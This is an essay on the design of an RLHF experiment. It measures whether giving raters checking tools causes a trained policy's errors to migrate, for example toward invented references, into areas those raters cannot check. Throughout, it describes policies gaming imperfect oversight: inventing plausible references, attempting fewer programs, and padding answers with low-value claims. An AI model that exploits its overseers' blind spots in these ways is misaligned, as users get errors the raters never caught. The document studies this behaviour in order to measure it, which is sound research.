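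Online platforms face a related problem. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, considers a video platform that tests a new ranking rule on some of its users. If the rule recommends more long videos, those users' behavior enters the data that train the platform's prediction models, which serve both groups. Comparing the groups then no longer estimates the difference between using the new rule for everyone and using it for no one. Si proposes reweighting the pooled data to resemble each group's own. In the rater experiment, researchers know which arm produced each label, so they can keep the labels separate, though each reward model then has fewer labels to train on.

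Arms can also share data less visibly, through older labels. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Meta's Llama 2 started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mix throughout training. If each arm added 20,000 labels to such a pool, its own raters would account for about 1.3% of the data. *BAFF* (2026), a study of tests in online advertising, describes a precaution against such sharing, in which one model received all the traffic for two days, until its training data contained no records from other models. In the rater experiment, each reward model should learn preferences only from its own arm's labels.

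### One reward model that knows the tool

An alternative that uses fewer resources is to fit one reward model to all the labels and include in its input which tool each rater had, so that the tool is no longer hidden context. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a precedent, a single reward model that receives different written instructions for different kinds of preference. In this experiment, the input might include a line stating that the rater could run code. Each arm would still have its own policy, and the reward model would always score that policy's outputs using that arm's line.

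A conditional reward model can use every arm's labels to learn what the arms have in common, such as a dislike of rambling answers. But it may share too much between arms. Most comparisons don't depend on a checkable error, so the rater's tool usually won't affect the choice, and the model may learn to ignore the line naming the tool even on the few comparisons where it matters. The result would be close to pooling, and the estimated effects would shrink toward zero. The model may also learn a penalty on references from the citation-lookup labels and apply it when scoring for the code-execution arm, which would hide migration in particular.

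Researchers could test for this before training any policy by scoring the same outputs with planted errors under every line, then comparing the changes in score with the differences between the arms' actual raters. Even a model that passed would be only one draw of the fitting process, so the team would have to refit it on new labels for each set of runs. Separate reward models are safer for the main comparison, and the conditional model could serve as a secondary analysis of the same labels.

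### Raters who switch, and raters who don't

Raters could switch between arms, working with a tool for some weeks and without it for others. This crossover design compares each rater with themselves, so differences in skill cancel out and the study needs fewer raters.

Raters who switch arms carry over what they learned with the tool. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who believes that nine in ten tidy programs work values a tidy program at 0.8. After weeks of watching tidy programs crash, the same rater may believe that only six in ten work, and the value falls to 0.2. When that rater goes back to reading without a tool, they are much harder to fool than a rater who never had one. The labels in the no-tool arm will then already penalize wrong benchmarks, and if invented references replace them there too, both the own effect and the cross effect will look too small. A break between periods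 probably won't help, because the rater has learned something true about the policy. Dandekar found that simple interventions shift people's beliefs about an agent, and with them their preferences, so this is a realistic worry.

Giving every rater the tool in the later period avoids this, but it confounds the tool's effect with those of rater experience and further policy training. Alternating tools within a single training run would be worse, because the policy's parameters retain the effects of earlier rewards. A crossover design is therefore fine for a pilot that measures only judgments. When the labels train policies, each arm needs its own raters, and replacements for raters who leave should be drawn at random from a common waiting list.

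Differences in skill matter more when each arm has different raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes models in which raters differ in $\beta$, the reliability parameter in Lang and colleagues' choice rule. If 16 of 40 raters can program and the team randomly assigns ten raters to each of four arms, an arm will get four programmers on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so one arm could easily get two and another six. Sorting raters by their skill test results and randomizing within each skill level gives every arm four programmers. The test should cover code and references separately, and raters shouldn't learn their results, since feedback on missed errors would teach them what to look for.

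Raters will know which tool they have, but they needn't know that others have different ones or that researchers are counting a particular kind of error. A rater in the code-execution arm who knew the hypothesis might start to scrutinize references, which could remove the effect under study. Ordinary quality control can reveal the hypothesis. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on their work. This worked well, with raters agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. In the tool experiment each arm would need its own chat room, and the staff who answer questions should follow the same script in all of them. They should not tell no-tool raters which programs failed, because that would give them the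 results of code execution.

### Why one round of labels is not enough

The simplest schedule is to collect all the labels on the starting policy's outputs and then train. If the policy later learns to invent references with plausible journal names and page numbers, it will produce outputs that no rater has judged, and whether they spread will depend on how the reward model extrapolates. The experiment could then miss migration that raters would have allowed, or report migration that they would have stopped.

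Ziegler and colleagues compared the two schedules using 60,000 labels for each. On summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with repeated labels to the one trained with one-time labels on the starting model in 64% of comparisons, according to the results table, though the introduction gives 71%. On news articles, they preferred it in 65%. The policy trained with one-time labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. The schedules did equally well on two simpler tasks, which rewarded cheerful or descriptive prose. The team couldn't afford to repeat training many times with human labels, and warned that one gap, on an automatic measure of summary quality, might be largely noise.

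Repeated rounds also change what raters see. In a round of 1,000 comparisons between two outputs, a policy that invents references in 4% of outputs shows raters about 80 such outputs, and one that does so in 14% shows them about 280. If raters keep accepting invented references, the reward model gets more evidence in favor of them, but if raters begin to notice them, their feedback will push the rate back down. A one-time schedule leaves out both reactions, which would occur wherever a company keeps collecting feedback.

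Fresh labels can be collected in batches rather than continuously. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run and found the system hard to debug. By the time they identified a careless rater, some of that person's labels might already have influenced training. They recommended batches, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted them, retraining on all the labels so far after each large batch. Batches suit a randomized experiment because the team can check each one before using it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes a roughly weekly cycle at companies, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes deploying several model snapshots at once. Mixing snapshots would show raters more varied errors, but every snapshot would have to come from the raters' own arm.

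The best evidence on how to run the rounds is a simulation, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which replaced the raters with a large reward model and ran four rounds with a small policy, labeling 1,000 instructions per round. The gap between the policy's training reward and its true reward narrowed from round to round, but improvements leveled off after about three rounds and a small gap remained after four. The most reliable method was to fit each round's reward model to all the labels so far and retrain the policy from the starting model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

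Restarting also suits this experiment because an accident in round one can't persist in the policy and be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Restarting may understate migration at a company that trains continuously, where early drift would remain. Four rounds is a reasonable plan, but Wolf and colleagues' results can't show how long raters with blind spots take to react to a changing policy, because their simulated rater had no tool, never learned and was always right by definition.

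### What to register in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before the data exist, so that readers can separate predictions from patterns researchers found afterwards. Zhang preregistered the split between training and test problems, the number of steps and seeds, the direction of each outcome, and a margin of 1.5 percentage points below which a difference in test performance would count as small. The difference was 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Without the preregistered margin, Zhang could have called 0.75 points either negligible or worrying.

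For the tool experiment, the main comparison might be the cross effect of code execution on invented references after round four, with the interaction as a secondary one. The plan should state the smallest cross effect worth detecting and which result would count against migration. Choosing one main comparison matters because three tools and three kinds of error give nine effects per round. If five of them are cross effects, none of the five is real, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% threshold is about 23%. Testing after every round raises that chance further.

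In an unplanned comparison, Zhang found that the model trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on test problems where those tests were weak, and the direction was the same in all five seeds. Because the comparison wasn't registered, Zhang judged it as one of 106 valid versions of the analysis. The adjusted p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.39, and the pattern did not replicate cleanly in two other families of models.

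The rules for counting errors need the same treatment. Zhang planned to begin training only after a hand check of 24 wrongly rewarded programs, but 8 of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests, and a replacement check of 20 also failed. Zhang then classified all 2,821 such programs instead of sampling, and required any future check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the method was sound. As the written rules became more careful, the share of programs counted as really wrong fell from 69% to 60% to 48%. Zhang had written three conclusions in advance, each for a different range of that share, and this prevented adjustments to the wording as the share changed.

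Auditors who count invented references will face unclear cases, such as a real paper with a misspelled author or a book that the catalogue lacks. The team should write rules for these cases using outputs from the starting policy and freeze the rules before the first policy finishes training. If a rule has to change later, the auditors should change it without knowing which arm each output came from, then recount every output under the new rule.

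## What tools do to raters' judgments

Preregistering the analysis won't help if the tool doesn't change raters' judgments. If raters who can run code accept as many wrong programs as raters who can't, the reward models in the two arms learn roughly the same thing, and finding no cross effect wouldn't be evidence that errors don't migrate. Any cross effect that appeared would have to come from some other difference between the arms, such as the time raters spend on each output.

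The examples assumed that the right tool cuts raters' false acceptance rate from 70% to 20%. If code execution cut it only to 60%, accepted code errors per training step would fall from 10.8 to 9.2, a change too small to distinguish from chance differences between training runs. The team should measure this drop before paying for any training, and the registered plan should state the smallest drop that justifies going ahead, perhaps a halving of the rate.

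### Measuring false acceptance with planted errors

Auditors begin with outputs that they have checked with every tool and found correct. They make a second copy of each with one planted error, such as a loop that skips the last item or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Each rater sees one of the two versions, chosen at random, and accepts or rejects it. The share of flawed copies that raters accept is the false acceptance rate. Raters who have merely become more suspicious will also accept fewer errors, so auditors also check how often raters reject the correct copies.

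| Raters | Accept flawed copy | Accept correct copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| No tool, warned that errors are common | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Code execution | 20% | 88% | 68 points |

The warned raters catch errors in 20 more of every 100 flawed programs, but they also reject 20 more of every 100 correct programs, so they are no better at telling flawed programs from correct ones.

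Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than verdicts, so the pilot should also show some raters both copies side by side. If a rater catches a share $d$ of the errors and otherwise picks at random, the flawed copy wins $(1-d)/2$ of the time, which is 35% for raters who catch 30% of errors and 10% for raters who catch 80%. If the flawed copy wins more often than that, the planted error made the answer more attractive, as an impressive but false benchmark result might.

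With 200 flawed copies per arm, a drop from 70% to 35% has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat more because judgments by the same rater tend to be similar. A pilot of this size is cheap compared with training. It is harder to know whether the planted errors resemble the ones a policy makes.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors checked that a model trained to criticize code missed each bug at least once in three attempts, although the team did not strictly enforce this. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than a second set, which raters had already found in ordinary work. The second set was bound to be easy because it left out every bug the raters had missed.

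Planted errors can also be too easy to find. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of automated peer review, researchers had a language model insert contradictions into papers. They warn that unnatural wording may make some of these easy to spot, and all the automated reviewers they tested did worse on real mistakes.

The pilot should therefore include natural errors. Auditors can find these, including ones that ordinary raters would miss, by checking a random sample of the starting policy's outputs with every tool. They should also make a harmless edit to each correct copy, so that raters can't identify the flawed copies by signs of editing. Once training starts, the team could plant a few errors in each round's work to check whether the tool still helps. It should leave raters' judgments of the outputs with planted errors out of the reward model's data.

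### Raters with and without help

The most detailed comparison is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The team asked people on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The team also built an assistant, a Gemini model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

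The assistant was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right on only about 60%, and raters did better. The team used these sentences to test which parts of the assistant's output help people.

Ten separate groups of about 72 raters took part. Raters without the assistant were right on 67.3% of the hard sentences. (One chart's caption gives 69.3%, but the detailed results fit the lower figure.) Raters who saw the assistant's search results were right on 68.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When raters also saw the quotations the assistant had selected, accuracy rose to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among nine forms of help. Raters shown two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, were right on 64.9%, which was not significantly worse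 than no help.

Splitting the sentences by whether the assistant's own verdict was right shows why more help was not always better.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

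The 45% follows by subtraction from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much, so their judgments improved on sentences the assistant got right and worsened on sentences it got wrong. Quotations improved judgments on the sentences it got right without worsening them on the others.

This is a reason to choose tools that return evidence, such as a program's output or a catalogue record, and leave the verdict to the rater. If a tool also gave verdicts, raters in that arm would miss some of the errors it misses, and the model's errors could move to whatever the tool wrongly approves.

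The study is less informative about search itself. Every group, including the one without the assistant, could research the sentences online, so the 68.7% only shows that ready-made search results add little for people who can already search. Accuracy also rises when raters accept more true sentences, so the false acceptance rate may have changed by more or less than the 6 points.

There is less controlled evidence on code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model (statements about what a program should do). They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If they accepted all the remaining incorrect assertions, the false acceptance rate was about one half.

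*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) comes closer to comparing raters with and without code execution. Eight participants used an editor that displays a program's values as it runs, and nine used one without this feature. The study compared whether each participant believed they had succeeded with whether their code was correct. That is the right measure, but 17 people are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely.

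McAleese and colleagues compared contractors reviewing code with and without CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code. All the contractors could run code and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Those who started from the model's criticisms wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors working alone caught far fewer of the bugs inserted into the programs than the model did. The team attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries. Because every contractor could run code, the study doesn't show how much doing so helped, but they still missed many bugs.

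The team wrote that an ideal evaluation would compare policies trained with and without the critic's help, but that this was expensive, so they assumed that raters who catch more bugs produce better policies. They acknowledged that a critic might also introduce consistent new biases into the labels. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the team's assumption. It found that models trained on experts' corrections to video captions performed better when the corrections were more accurate and complete.

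### Being given a tool and using it

Raters may not use the tools they have. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), the most common way to evaluate generated code was quick visual inspection, which 74% of the programmers who answered said they often used. Fewer said they often ran the code (69%) or consulted the documentation for the software it relied on (38%), and people generally used slower methods less. These programmers presumably wanted working code for themselves, and a rater who will never use the program has less reason to run it.

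People can also use tools in very different ways. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they check generated code. Some only looked for error messages, while others wrote test cases or compared the result with a separate implementation.

There are two effects to estimate. The effect of assignment is the difference in false acceptance between all raters given the tool, whether or not they used it, and all raters given none. The effect among users is the tool's effect on false acceptance in the judgments where raters use it because they have it.

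Suppose raters in the no-tool arm accept 70 of 100 wrong programs. Raters in the code-execution arm run 60 of the 100 and accept 12 of those. They only read the other 40 and accept 34, for a total of 46. The effect of being assigned the tool is therefore a drop of 24 points. If that drop came entirely from the 60 programs that raters ran, the effect of running the code on those programs is a drop of 24 in 60, or 40 points.

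Raters accepted 85% of the programs they only read and 20% of the ones they ran. This 65-point difference overstates the tool's effect, because the two sets of programs differ in other ways too. If raters accept 34 of the 40 unrun programs with or without the tool, then without it they would have accepted 36 of the other 60, or 60%. Raters may have run the programs that already looked suspicious, or the more careful raters may have run more programs.

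Some no-tool raters might also run code on their own computers. The general formula allows for this:

$$\text{effect among users} = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{tool}}}{u_{\text{tool}} - u_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $A$ is an arm's false acceptance rate and $u$ is the share of judgments where raters use the tool. The formula assumes that access to a tool doesn't affect judgments where raters don't use it.

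The policy's incentives depend on the effect of assigning the tool, because the reward model learns from every label in the arm, whether or not the rater used the tool. With 15.4 code errors per training step, raters who accept 46% of them let through 7.1, more than twice the 3.1 in the earlier example. Researchers should compare the arms as assigned, because dropping the raters who ignored the tool would leave a more diligent group in one arm only. The effect among raters who used the tool can still help diagnose problems. If it is large but few raters use the tool, a better interface or more training might help. If it is small, the tool itself needs work.

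Requiring raters to run every program would increase tool use, but it might produce many cursory runs, and the results would apply less well to companies that let raters choose whether to run programs. The interface should at least log each run or search. The logs could show whether raters skip certain outputs, such as long programs that need setting up. If they do, a policy could learn to hide errors in those programs, and code errors would move from one kind of program to another rather than to citations.

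### Time and care

A tool also changes how raters work, which can alter their judgments even when the tool exposes no error. Whether these changes count as confounds depends on the question. A company deciding whether to buy its raters a code runner wants to know the total effect, including side effects. Researchers who want to know whether errors move because raters can't check them have to separate the effect of checking from the side effects. Most of the controls need only raters and planted errors, so the team can test them in the pilot and add training runs only for a control that changes judgments.

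Tools usually take time. In Jain and colleagues' study, every form of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them the most without making them significantly more accurate. So extra time doesn't guarantee better judgments, but it could explain part of a tool's effect. To control for this, a time-matched arm gives raters no tool but lets them spend as long on each output as raters with the tool do.

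Raters without tools can be given either the total time that code-execution raters spend or only the time they spend reading. Suppose no-tool raters spend 8 minutes on each output, while code-execution raters spend 12 minutes, 5 running the program and 7 reading. Giving no-tool raters 12 minutes tests whether the longer total explains why code-execution raters catch more code errors. Limiting no-tool raters to 7 minutes tests whether less reading time explains why code-execution raters miss more invented references.

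Giving raters a tool also suggests to them that outputs contain errors, which could make them more careful. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one sentence telling two language models to verify what they were reviewing roughly doubled the share of planted errors they detected. Motivation had a smaller effect on people. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for reaching 80% accuracy. Among raters without the assistant, overall accuracy on the hard sentences was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. On the sentences the assistant had got wrong, which were also harder for people, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that was barely significant at the usual threshold.

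A placebo tool can show how much of a real tool's effect comes from raters taking more care. It takes up the same space on the screen and requires similar effort, but it can't expose an error. It could re-indent a program and number its lines, or convert a reference from one citation style to another. The instructions should describe it truthfully as a display aid, since raters who thought it checked correctness might trust outputs more. If raters accept 70% of wrong programs with no tool, 62% with the placebo and 46% with code execution, greater care accounts for about 8 of the 24 points. The placebo could also make raters read references more carefully. If the code runner did the same, that extra care would hide any movement of errors into references.

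Training can also make raters more careful. Raters who are given a code runner need to learn it, so they may spend more time with the research team than raters without tools. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year as they wrote test conversations for chatbots. The group in direct contact with the researchers spent longer on the task and produced better conversations than the group that communicated through an intermediary. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and pay also differed, so direct contact may not have caused the difference, but giving every arm the same hours of training is an easy precaution.

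### Trust and taste

A partial check can make raters trust the parts they haven't checked. A rater who runs a program on one input and sees a sensible result may conclude that the whole answer is reliable and accept any invented reference in it. In a related result, low-quality explanations made the programmers who judged assertions less accurate and more confident.

The pilot can test for this by planting two errors, a broken program and an invented reference, so that outputs contain neither, either one, or both. The key comparison is how often raters accept an invented reference next to a working program, with and without code execution. If they accept 70% without the tool and 80% with it, accepted citation errors rise from 7.2 to 8.2 per training step.

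That rise would be another route to migration, separate from the competition for reward described earlier, in which invented references spread even though raters judge them as before. A team that finds migration will want to know which route produced it, because a better interface would reduce only the trust effect. One candidate is a form that asks raters for separate verdicts on the program, the references and the remaining claims, with "not checked" as an option. Every arm would have to use the same form.

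Tools may also change what raters like. Raters with citation lookup might come to enjoy following up references and prefer answers with more of them, and raters with a code runner might prefer answers that include a program. Preferences about form can be strong whatever tools raters have. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers were less likely to adopt AI-generated JavaScript if it had no comments, although comments don't affect what a program does.

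The team can detect a change in taste by having raters in each arm compare pairs of correct answers that differ only in length, in the number of real references or in whether they include code. If raters with code execution choose the answer with more references 60% of the time and raters without tools do so 50% of the time, the tool has changed their taste, and some of any increase in invented references may come from an increase in references overall. The team can't remove this effect without overriding the raters, but it can measure it in each round.

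### Dropout and practice

Raters who find a tool tedious may quit, and those who remain will differ from the original group. Suppose each arm has ten careful raters, who accept 50% of wrong programs, and ten careless ones, who accept 90%, for an average of 70%. If six of the careless raters leave the code-execution arm, its average falls to 61%, even if nobody runs a program. Replacing the six at random from a waiting list with the same mix raises the average only to 64%.

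The team should replace any rater who leaves with one of the same skill level. A paid trial period before assignment would let people who dislike the work leave without affecting the comparison. The team should report how many raters left each arm and recompute the results twice, assuming first that the missing raters would have accepted every error and then that they would have accepted none. Each arm should supply the same number of labels rather than work the same hours, because an arm with slower raters would otherwise give its reward model less data. Jain and colleagues counted only the first 42 ratings from each person in their ten-group comparison, so that fast raters wouldn't dominate.

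Practice also changes how much a tool helps. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy on the hard sentences without the assistant rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the assistant's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Raters in this round could take part in several conditions, so some may have carried habits from one to another. Still, a tool that passes the pilot could have little effect by the fourth round, which is a reason to keep hiding planted errors in the work.

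### Raters who bring their own tools

Raters with an internet connection can look up references, run programs or ask a chatbot, whether or not the experiment gives them tools. A code-execution rater who privately looks up references could therefore hide the cross effect. Published measurements of such behavior cover crowd workers answering survey questions or writing free text, and they vary widely.

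Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on the crowdsourcing platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They counted participants as likely chatbot users if their copying and pasting suggested it or they admitted it, and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using a chatbot, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using one for open-ended questions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues also surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 said they had noticed chatbot use. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed it, which suggests that some of the others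 had missed it.

Detecting chatbot use will probably be harder in a rating task. Xu and Malkin's method relied mostly on text that participants pasted into answer boxes, but a rater who asks a chatbot which of two outputs is better only needs to click a button. Asking raters to write a short reason for each choice would restore some of that evidence. Speed is a poor clue to chatbot use. Many researchers in the other survey treated unusually fast work as a sign of it, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than the rest (a median of about 607 seconds versus 372). That difference could be due to chance.

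Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it remained at 27.5% or higher, and 29.4% of responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In February 2026, the team also tested AI agents that operate a web browser, and one could get around the block by typing its answers.

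The same restrictions have to apply in every arm. The strictest option is for raters to work on supervised computers that can open only the rating screen and the arm's own tool. If supervising everyone is too expensive, supervising a subgroup of the no-tool arm can show how much outside help the rest of that arm uses. If supervised raters accept 70% of invented references and similarly skilled remote raters accept 55%, the remote group is probably getting outside help, which would make the effects of citation lookup look smaller than they are.

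## Measuring where the errors went

Planted errors measure how well each arm's raters catch mistakes. The experiment's outcome is how many mistakes the finished policies make, and the raters shouldn't count those because the arms differ in how many they miss. Under the earlier assumption, raters accept 70% of errors without the right tool and 20% with it. If the no-tool policy makes 24 code errors per 100 outputs and the code-execution policy makes 8, no-tool raters will find about 7 of the 24, and raters who can run code will find about 6 of the 8. The raters' counts would be nearly the same for both policies, although the tool removed two thirds of the errors.

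### The gold audit

The gold audit therefore relies on people who have every tool and don't know which arm produced each output. Every finished policy answers the same held-out prompts, the same number of times and with the same settings. A program then removes anything that identifies the policy and shuffles the outputs of all arms together. Style could still reveal the arm, since raters with a code runner may have taught their policy to write more programs. So once the auditors have finished, they can guess which arm each output came from. If they do better than chance, the team should check whether the better guessers found larger effects.

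One output can contain a broken function and two invented references, so the auditors need to split it into functions, references and factual statements and judge each one. Splitting is unreliable. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran an automatic claim extractor twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also labeled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 weren't claims. Functions and references have clearer boundaries than factual statements, but it is still safer for one person to split each output before anyone judges it, so that all auditors work from the same list.

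The auditors then sort each error by which tool exposes it. They use each tool in the same restricted form the raters had, so they can't see abstracts in the catalogue.

| Error | Does running the code expose it? | Does the catalogue expose it? | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function crashes on an empty list | Yes | No | Code error |
| A reference matches no published work | No | Yes | Citation error |
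| A real paper doesn't support the claim it accompanies | No | No | Outside both tools |
| A false benchmark result cites a paper that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Exposed by both |

The errors outside both tools need their own count, because code errors and citation errors could both move there.

Sorting errors by the wording of auditors' notes is quicker, but it can produce a pattern that isn't real. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which describes a system that generates English test questions for schools, sorted faults by looking for keywords in an automated judge's feedback. An independent model then sorted 450 faulty questions again from the same feedback. The keyword rule had shown a heavy concentration of faulty distractors (the wrong options) in multiple-choice questions, with a score of +80.7, but the independent labels gave −7.3. Feedback on a multiple-choice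 question discusses the distractors whatever the fault is, and an auditor's note on an answer full of references will probably mention the references whatever the error is.

Misclassifying errors can hide migration even when auditors do it at the same rate in every arm. If auditors record one code error in ten as a citation error, they add 2.4 false citation errors per 100 outputs in the no-tool arm but only 0.8 in the code-execution arm, which has fewer code errors. The measured rise in citation errors is then 1.6 per 100 outputs too small. Overlooked errors distort the measured rise less. If auditors find 90% of the invented references in each arm, they measure a rise of 7 as 6.3.

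Two auditors should independently judge at least a random sample of the outputs, with a third to settle disagreements. The team should report how often the two agreed on each kind of error, and recompute the effects using each auditor's verdicts alone. Agreement can be modest. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the two annotators, who didn't see the automatic verdicts, agreed on 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Auditors who run programs will presumably agree more often than people who judge factual claims.

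The choice of evidence can matter even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. Auditors should therefore use the same catalogue and archive for every arm and record "not found" separately from "does not exist".

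### Own and cross effects

Let $Y_a^k$ be the number of errors of kind $k$ per 100 outputs in arm $a$, averaged over the arm's training runs. For a tool $t$ that exposes errors of kind $k_t$, the effects are

$$\text{own effect}(t) = Y_t^{k_t} - Y_{\text{none}}^{k_t}$$

$$\text{cross effect}(t, k) = Y_t^{k} - Y_{\text{none}}^{k} \quad \text{for } k \neq k_t$$

Both effects subtract the no-tool arm's error rate. If policies in that arm make 24 code errors and 24 citation errors per 100 outputs, and giving raters code execution cuts code errors to 8, the tool's own effect is 8 − 24 = −16 code errors per 100 outputs. Citation errors could stay the same, rise or fall.

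| Arm | Code errors | Citation errors | Citation errors as a share of both | Cross effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 24 | 24 | 50% | |
| Code execution, if it only removes code errors | 8 | 24 | 75% | 0 |
| Code execution, if errors migrate | 8 | 31 | 79% | +7 |
| Code execution, if the policy improves generally | 8 | 20 | 71% | −4 |

The citation share rises steeply in all three cases, mostly because there are fewer code errors. It rises by 21 points even when citation errors become rarer. The share would stay at 50% only if code execution also cut citation errors by two thirds, though it can't detect them. The share differs by only 4 points between removal and migration, whereas the cross effect is 0 in removal and +7 in migration. Whether a measured cross effect of +7 can be distinguished from chance differences between runs depends on how many runs each arm has.

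### What goes missing without a no-tool arm

Comparing two tool arms with each other can't show whether errors have moved. Suppose the code-execution policies make 8 code errors and 31 citation errors per 100 outputs, and the citation-lookup policies make 31 code errors and 8 citation errors. These results are compatible with very different error rates in the no-tool arm.

| Errors of each kind in the no-tool arm | Own effect of each tool | Cross effect of each tool | What happened |
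|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | −23 | 0 | Removal only |
| 24 | −16 | +7 | Migration |
| 35 | −27 | −4 | General improvement |

The gap in citation errors between the two arms is 31 − 8 = 23. This equals the cross effect of code execution minus the own effect of citation lookup, because the no-tool rate cancels out:

$$Y_{\text{code}}^{\text{cit}} - Y_{\text{lookup}}^{\text{cit}} = \left(Y_{\text{code}}^{\text{cit}} - Y_{\text{none}}^{\text{cit}}\right) - \left(Y_{\text{lookup}}^{\text{cit}} - Y_{\text{none}}^{\text{cit}}\right)$$

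Each row of the table adds up to 23 (0 + 23, 7 + 16 and −4 + 27). Running more policies in the two tool arms would make the estimate of 23 more precise, but the cross effect would still be unknown.

The starting policy can't replace the no-tool arm as the baseline either. If it makes 24 citation errors per 100 outputs, and training with either no-tool or code-execution raters would raise that to 31, the tool's cross effect is zero. Comparing the code-execution policy with the starting policy would wrongly attribute the rise of 7 to the tool.

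### Fewer claims, vaguer claims and copied claims

A policy can also make fewer errors by attempting less. If broken programs lower its reward, it may write fewer programs and describe the method in words instead. In the following example, the own effect of code execution is −16 whether the policy has learned to write better programs or has mostly stopped writing them.

| Per 100 outputs | Programs | Broken | Working | Broken share |
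|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| Code execution, better programs | 60 | 8 | 52 | 13% |
| Code execution, fewer programs | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

Cross effects have the same ambiguity. If the no-tool policy cites 120 works and invents one in five, it has 24 invented references. A code-execution policy that cites 155 works and also invents one in five has 31, but only because it cites more works.

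Errors per 100 outputs should remain the main measure, because every arm gets the same prompts and a policy can't change how many it answers. The number of references and their subjects do depend on the policy, so the two arms' references aren't comparable samples. Errors per reference are still useful for showing how a cross effect came about.

An error rate per claim can be misleading on its own. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retested had the highest precision (the share of claims supported by evidence) on biographies, at 37.4% versus 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers averaged only 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10.1% if answers with no claims scored zero and 78.1% if the researchers left those answers out.

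The opposite distortion is padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model, warns that penalizing the share of false claims can lead a model to add true but low-value statements, which lowers the share without correcting anything. Counting only correct claims also encourages a model to make more claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that adds points for each correct claim and subtracts a small amount for every claim, correct or not. Without that subtraction, the model would gain by making many claims, including wrong ones.

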